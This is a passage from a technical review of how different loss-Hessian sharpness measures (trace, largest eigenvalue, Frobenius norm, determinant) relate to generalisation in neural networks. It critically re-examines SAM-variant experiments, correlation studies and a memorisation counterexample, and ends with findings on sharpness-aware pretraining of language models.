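On the full CIFAR-10 set, the three penalties score within 0.14 points of each other and about half a point below SAM. On the full CIFAR-100 set, they score 1.0 to 1.5 points below SAM. With wrong labels, the trace and Frobenius penalties beat SAM by about two points and SGD by more than four on CIFAR-10, but SAM and adaptive SAM still score highest on CIFAR-100.

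### How much of this is noise

With four runs per method, two means must differ by about 2.4 times the standard error of their difference to pass an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level. On full CIFAR-10, the trace and Frobenius penalties differ by 0.08 points, below the threshold of 0.21. With a tenth of the images, the threshold rises to about 3 points, so the experiment on that subset had little chance of detecting any realistic difference.

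The trace penalty scores higher than the Frobenius penalty in five of the nine rows and lower in four. The difference passes the t-test only on full CIFAR-100, where the trace penalty scores higher. If the two penalties were equally good, nine tests would still produce at least one such difference about 37 per cent of the time.

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that their penalties are particularly useful when data are limited, citing Frob-SAM's 1.5-point lead over SAM on the reduced CIFAR-10 set. That lead is only 1.1 standard errors, and plain SGD scored higher than both methods.

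The tuning was also uneven. Frob-SAM was tuned over 12 combinations of penalty weight and perturbation radius, and the trace and determinant versions over three each, while SAM and adaptive SAM used one fixed setting per dataset. The best of 12 equally good settings tends to score higher than the best of three by chance. If the settings were chosen using the same test scores, this effect would give Frob-SAM an advantage of about 0.8 points on the reduced CIFAR-100 set, which is its entire lead over the trace penalty there.

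On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the determinant version, Det-SAM, scored below the trace version by far too much for the difference to be noise, but it also used a much smaller penalty weight. In the six rows where the two methods used the same weight, their scores differ by at most 0.56 points, as expected if Det-SAM is nearly a trace penalty. However, the tuning also tried the larger weight for Det-SAM, and if the two methods coincide, it is unclear why that weight was not selected.

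Frob-SAM mostly penalises the gradient at the radii used. The experiment therefore compares two approximate trace penalties with an approximate gradient penalty. It gives good evidence that perturbing the weights helps when some training labels are wrong, but almost none about which function of the loss Hessian H to penalise.

### Newer tests of single penalties

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison, but newer papers test one or two measures at a time. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) penalised either the trace or the largest eigenvalue of a ResNet-18's last-layer Hessian. They multiplied each by the squared norm of that layer's weights, as in the simplified relative flatness of Adilova and colleagues. They trained on CIFAR-10 with three seeds and no data augmentation.

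Over the last 50 of 250 epochs, validation accuracy averaged 78.1 per cent with SGD, 78.6 with the largest-eigenvalue penalty and 80.5 with SAM. Two versions of the trace penalty scored between SGD and the largest-eigenvalue penalty. This ordering is fragile because the simpler trace version had more epochs with at least 79 per cent accuracy than the eigenvalue penalty did, although all of those epochs came from one seed. The trace and eigenvalue penalties also had the same coefficient, even though the trace is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue.

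There is a further reason to expect little from either penalty. The trace for the last layer is the average over examples of

(sum over classes of p(1 − p)) × (squared length of the features),

where p is the predicted probability of a class. Once the network is confident about every training image, this is almost zero. SGD fitted 99.96 per cent of the training images, so a penalty of this kind probably had little effect late in training.

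Han and colleagues also tried adding plain Gaussian noise to all the weights, which penalises the trace of the whole Hessian at a finite radius. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0625 per weight gave an accuracy of 81.6 per cent, more than a percentage point above SAM with the same weight decay. In a separate test, they replaced SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length, and accuracy was 76.5 per cent, no better than SGD's 76.7 per cent.

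Both random perturbations penalise the trace, but at very different strengths. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the second-order formula at a trace of 5,000 gives a penalty of about 0.0000006 for a random step of length 0.05 and about 10 for the Gaussian noise. The first penalty is too small to matter, and the second is so large that the quadratic approximation cannot hold. The noise also lowered training accuracy to 88 per cent, whereas SAM fitted nearly every training image, so the effect of the noise was not limited to which perfectly fitting solution training reached.

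Penalising the largest eigenvalue more directly has not helped either. Zhang, Sun and Liu compared SAM with Eigen-SAM on CIFAR-100 in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025). With three architectures, Eigen-SAM scored 70.51, 74.80 and 82.81 per cent, while SAM scored 70.53, 74.86 and 83.55 per cent.

### Ranking networks by their sharpness

A second kind of evidence comes from training many networks in different ways and checking whether the flatter ones have a smaller generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss). In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Measures based on flatness did better than those based on weight norms or margins. Cheng and colleagues report that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored 0.360 and 0.398 on a version of Kendall's rank correlation.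 Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 0.398 corresponds to about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order.

Later studies were less favourable. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, found that the largest eigenvalue does not always predict generalisation, even among networks trained with standard methods. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found no strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across a range of modern architectures and training settings. This was also true of adaptive sharpness, so the rescaling problem cannot fully explain the lack of a strong correlation.

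Cheng and colleagues made two changes, measuring sharpness at large as well as tiny perturbations and pairing each sharpness measure with a measure of the network's complexity. They used four measures of each kind, which gave 16 pairs. The sharpness measures were the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, each in its usual form and in a finite-scale form based on changes in loss. The complexity measures were the size of the weights, the size of the network's outputs and two norms built from products of weights.

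For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimiser, they trained at least 48 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left between 24 and 58 per combination. They then examined every pair in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which that network still had the larger generalisation gap. Guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent.

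### The size of the perturbation

For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, pairing the usual trace with the size of the weights gives a contradiction rate of 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing. The finite-scale trace lowers this to 3.4 per cent. For the largest eigenvalue, the finite-scale version lowers the rate from 33.0 to 6.0 per cent. In VGG-13, another convolutional network, also without batch normalisation, the rate falls from 61.0 to 3.0 per cent for the trace and from 59.0 to 5.6 per cent for the largest eigenvalue. Because of results like these, Cheng and colleagues treat the perturbation radius as more important than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue.

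The choice of measure matters more when sharpness is the only predictor of the gap. The next table gives the percentage of all network pairs that each measure puts in the wrong order.

| Networks | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Finite-scale trace | Finite-scale largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 13.3 | 26.9 |
| VGG-13 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 21.2 | 32.8 |
| ResNet-18, no normalisation | 63.4 | 59.5 | 19.1 | 30.2 |
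| VGG-13, no normalisation | 56.8 | 55.6 | 17.5 | 27.8 |
| Wide ResNet | 46.0 | 42.0 | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Vision transformer | 84.8 | 77.3 | 26.6 | 55.3 |
| Wide ResNet, no normalisation | 58.1 | 59.5 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Vision transformer, no normalisation | 39.4 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 26.5 |

The trace's average error rate is 36 points lower with finite perturbations than with tiny ones. With finite perturbations, the trace has a lower error rate than the largest eigenvalue in seven of the eight rows, by ten points on average.

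This result does not clearly favor the trace, because the two finite-scale measures move the weights different distances. Both use a scale of 0.5. For the trace, every weight is changed randomly, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. For the largest eigenvalue, 0.5 is the length of the whole perturbation after dividing each weight's change by the weight's size. In a network with millions of weights, the trace version therefore moves thousands of times further. The search for the worst direction may also miss it, which would add error only to the eigenvalue version.

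In six of the eight rows, the usual trace does worse than guessing. The networks' growing confidence probably explains part of this. Their training loss is almost zero, so the gap nearly equals the test loss. As a network becomes more confident, its Hessian shrinks, but each of its mistakes adds more to the test loss, so a small trace can accompany a large gap. Pairing the trace with the size of the outputs should then help, and it does for ResNet-18 trained with SGD, where the pair's contradiction rate is 1.2 per cent. The rate is 44.1 per cent for ResNet-18 trained with AdamW, which has a different implicit bias.

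Some networks fit neither account. For the wide ResNet without normalisation, even the best of the 16 pairs is wrong in 27.7 per cent of cases. Cheng and colleagues did not test the Frobenius norm or the determinant.

Training-set curvature can also mislead because the largest eigenvalue, like the trace, can be far larger on test images, as Wu and colleagues found.

### Measuring how unequal the eigenvalues are

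The paper on Rényi sharpness by Zhang and colleagues proposes that generalisation depends on how evenly curvature is spread over the eigenvalues, rather than on its total. They divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace, so that the eigenvalues add up to 1 like probabilities, and compute the Rényi entropy of the result. Rényi sharpness is minus that entropy. The entropy has an adjustable order α, and at α = 2 the measure reduces to

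2 log(‖H‖ / tr(H)),

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. A layer whose eigenvalues are all 100 is therefore exactly as flat as one whose eigenvalues are all 0.01. This measure also conflicts with the pseudo-determinant. For a given trace, equal eigenvalues give the lowest Rényi sharpness but the highest product.

In experiments with ResNets and a vision transformer, Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than did the trace or the sharpness measures behind SAM and adaptive SAM. However, the researchers varied the parameter α and reported the value with the highest correlation, and they calculated Rényi sharpness for each layer as well as for the whole network. They gave SAM and adaptive SAM a similar advantage by searching over 13 radii, but the trace has no parameter to adjust.

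One of the two generalisation bounds hardly depends on the new measure. The entropy enters this bound through the factor exp(−entropy/n), where n is the number of weights in the layer, and the entropy is at most log n. For a layer with 1,000 weights, the factor differs by less than 1 per cent between the least even spectrum and the most even one.

The RSAM training method replaces the Hessian with squared gradient entries. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, it scored 75.71 per cent with a ResNet-56, against 75.20 for adaptive SAM and 74.86 for SAM. With a wide ResNet, the scores were 83.67, 83.56 and 83.55, in the same order. These gains are small, and because of the replacement they provide little evidence about the effect of penalising the evenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

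### A flattest network that has only memorised

Correlations between flatness and generalisation can fail because of how researchers choose or train the networks, but there are also counterexamples to the idea that flatness alone explains generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives some. It proves that the flattest networks generalise in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks do not generalise, and training that reduces sharpness can produce networks that don't either. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks do not generalise, but training that reduces sharpness still produces networks that do.

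A small example shows how a network can be as flat as possible and still do poorly on new data. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with a bias, learns from n examples. The loss is half the average squared error, so at a perfect fit the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters.

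Let a unit respond to an example with value h and have outgoing weight a. Its contribution to the squared gradient is

h² + a²(d + 1) ≥ 2√(d + 1) × |a|h.

The products ah of the active units must add up to the label, which is 1 or −1, so the trace is at least 2√(d + 1).

Two networks reach this minimum. The first has learned the rule and uses four units, one for each combination of the first two signs. The second has one unit for each training example. Each unit's incoming weights are proportional to its example, and its bias is negative enough that it responds only to that example. On a new input, none of these units activate and the output is 0, so the second network has only memorised the training set.

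A trace penalty cannot distinguish between these networks, but the other measures can. In the memorising network, different examples use different weights, so their gradients are perpendicular and the n non-zero eigenvalues are all equal. No other way of dividing the same trace among at most n eigenvalues gives a smaller Frobenius norm or a smaller largest eigenvalue. In the network that has learned the rule, examples share units, which makes some eigenvalues much larger than others. With d = 30 and 100 examples, 25 for each combination of signs, the values are:

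| Network | Trace | Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the examples | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Has learned the rule | 11.1 | about 3.2 | about 1.6 |

Minimising the Frobenius norm or the largest eigenvalue exactly would therefore select memorisation. Minimising the pseudo-determinant would favour the rule if both Hessians have 100 non-zero eigenvalues, because the product of terms with a fixed sum is largest when the terms are equal. Similarly, for the matrix with one missing entry, minimising the trace or the pseudo-determinant selected the low-rank completion, while minimising the largest eigenvalue selected its opposite.

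The example depends on the biases. Without them, every unit with non-zero incoming weights responds to at least a quarter of all possible inputs, so no unit can respond to only one example in a large training set. The example also assumes exact minimisation and at least as many hidden units as training examples. When the trace is equal at both solutions, the starting weights and the training path determine which one the network reaches. That could be why sharpness-reducing methods can still generalise when memorising solutions are just as flat.

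### When the weights never settle

These measures describe a single point in weight space, but training at a high learning rate may never settle at one. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues prove a bound on generalisation error for the set of weights that the optimiser keeps visiting (*Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, 2026). The bound depends on a dimension of that set, which they calculate from how much each update stretches or shrinks small displacements. They argue that this dimension involves the complete Hessian spectrum and "partial determinants", which neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue can capture.

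The relevant matrix here is I − ηH, where η is the learning rate, so this does not support a penalty on the determinant of H. Each eigenvalue λ of H gives a stretching factor equal to the size of 1 − ηλ. Tuci and colleagues model their dimension on the Lyapunov dimension, which is roughly the number of directions one can include, starting with the most stretched, before the product of their stretching factors falls below 1. With η = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 25, 1 and 5, the factors are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running products are 1.5, 1.35 and 0.675, so the dimension is between 2 and 3. Raising the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 4 changes its factor from 0.9 to 0.6, and the dimension falls below 2. This increase in curvature improves the bound, but all three penalties would discourage it.

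### Language models

Recent work on language models has focused on the trace and the largest eigenvalue. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights using AdamW or SAM. They expected SAM to lower the trace because their batches were small, and SAM provably lowers the trace when each batch contains one example.

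SAM's loss after pretraining was similar to AdamW's or worse, but models trained with SAM got less worse when they were changed afterwards. Fine-tuning a model with 60 million weights on computer code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by about 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, when both versions reached the same loss on the code. OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, was also trained for a further 50 billion tokens (units of text). Compared with the standard recipe, SAM reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40 per cent after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

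Rounding the weights is one of the few cases in which there is a theoretical reason to prefer one measure over the others. Independent rounding errors of equal variance raise the average loss in proportion to the trace. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, so the curvature in that direction matters. The trace indicates that curvature only if the curvature is close to the average over all directions.

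However, the experiments cannot distinguish between the effects of the measures. Higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay periods also reduced forgetting, and Watts and colleagues chose those methods because theory links the learning rate to the largest eigenvalue.

Other work uses the trace to monitor or compare language models. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as a signal alongside validation loss, and estimates it from squared gradient lengths on tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The estimate is accurate only if the model fits the data well. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) includes the trace as a candidate predictor of how well models of molecules perform on later tasks. Comparable tests of the Frobenius norm or the determinant on language models seem to be missing.
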